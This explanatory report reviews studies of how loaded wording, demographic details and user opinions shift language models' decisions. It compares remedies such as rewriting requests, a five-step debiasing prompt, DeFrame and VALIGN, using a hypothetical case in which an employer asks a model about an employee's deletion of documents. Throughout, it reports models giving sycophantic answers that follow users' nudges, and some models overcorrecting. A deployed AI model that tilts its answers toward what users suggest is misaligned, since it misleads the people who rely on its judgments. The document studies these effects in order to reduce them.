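Christian and Mazor's results suggest that rewriting a request to leave out a detail works better than asking the model to ignore it. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave without those details. For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. Telling it to ignore race and gender increased the distance to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. These instructions reduced some differences between groups, but they also changed the answers in other ways.

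Even a clean copy of the scenario did not help when the original was still in the conversation, where the distance was 7.25. Sending the clean copy to a new conversation solves the problem because the model there never sees the original details. An employer should therefore rewrite "Why did Dana delete the documents?" before the request reaches the model that decides, rather than ask that model to disregard the wording.

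But automatic rewriting can fail. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own request to a fresh copy, it never stated the person's race or gender, but gendered pronouns remained in 18% to 33% of requests, depending on the instruction. A presupposition may be harder to remove because there is no single word to delete. A rewriting model could turn the question into "What were Dana's reasons for the deletion?", which sounds neutral but still assumes her guilt.

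Asking for unproved assumptions first is closer to what Dana needs. Bhalla and Gligorić measured how much an opinion such as "It is probably not the case" changes a model's answer to a yes/no question:

S = log₁₀[P(yes | nudged towards yes) / P(yes | nudged towards no)]

A score of 0 means that the nudge has no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model says yes ten times as often when nudged towards yes. In the five-step remedy, the model identifies what the user suggests, considers the answer under the opposite suggestion, draws on general knowledge, answers as if the user had assumed nothing, and then gives a final answer. Ten worked examples show the model how to follow these steps. For the strongest nudges, the remedy reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 (saying yes about 25 times as often) to 0.02.

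With the remedy, Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected. Its score for the strongest nudges was −0.37, so it said yes less than half as often when the user favoured yes. A similar overcorrection could make a model doubt Dana's guilt because an investigator asserted it, even with a log in the file. The experiment compared one-word answers with answers that included reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from reasoning in general. A version of the remedy for the personnel file could be "List every claim in my question that the file doesn't prove. Then say what the file shows about who deleted the documents."

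A plain instruction not to be sycophantic had mixed effects and made some models worse. Hwang and colleagues found that an instruction to be objective raised the rate of changed decisions to between 51% and 53% in all three of their models, and that asking for a rationale first also raised it. Random choices between two options would produce a rate of about 50%, so the instruction may have changed the models' answers generally rather than made them more sensitive to wording. Reasoning helped in Elkins and Chun's audit, where support for an action varied across wordings by 20 points for a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and by 47 points for the non-reasoning version.

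In DeFrame's main test, as in Dana's case, the evidence was inconclusive. Each question described people from two social groups without enough information to choose between them, so the right answer was "unknown". The model answered, rewrote the question with the opposite slant, wrote itself a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revised its answer. Averaged over eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the bias score fell by 93%.

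A simpler version of the method, which only asks the model to revise its first answer, had mixed results with Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about disability, it reduced the gap between wordings from 12.3 to 2.1 on the benchmark's scale, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. For questions about gender, revision alone increased the gap from 3.9 to 5.1, and the full method reduced it only to 2.5.

DeFrame would need a change before it could help Dana. The opposite of "Why did Dana delete the documents?" is "Why didn't Dana delete the documents?", and the file doesn't support what either question presupposes. The alternative question should be "Who deleted the documents?"

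VALIGN works without training the model. It adds an instruction to decide by core values, pushes the model's activations towards a direction associated with those values, and removes directions associated with urgency and vividness. An employer can't alter the activations of a closed model that it reaches over the internet. Adding only a similar instruction to the standing instructions reduced the share of changed decisions by about 8, 1 and 10 percentage points in the three models. Core values may help a model choose between two patients who need the same bed, but they can't help it establish a fact, such as who used a shared account.

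The easiest remedy for Dana's employer is to edit the form that investigators fill in. Changing "why" to "whether" takes a minute and adds no requests. An investigator who has seen a log would lose a way of hinting at it, so the form should also include the question "What evidence shows who did it?" The employer can rerun the 200 files with the new form to check that the shift has gone and that the model still finds people guilty when the evidence proves it. The employer should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.
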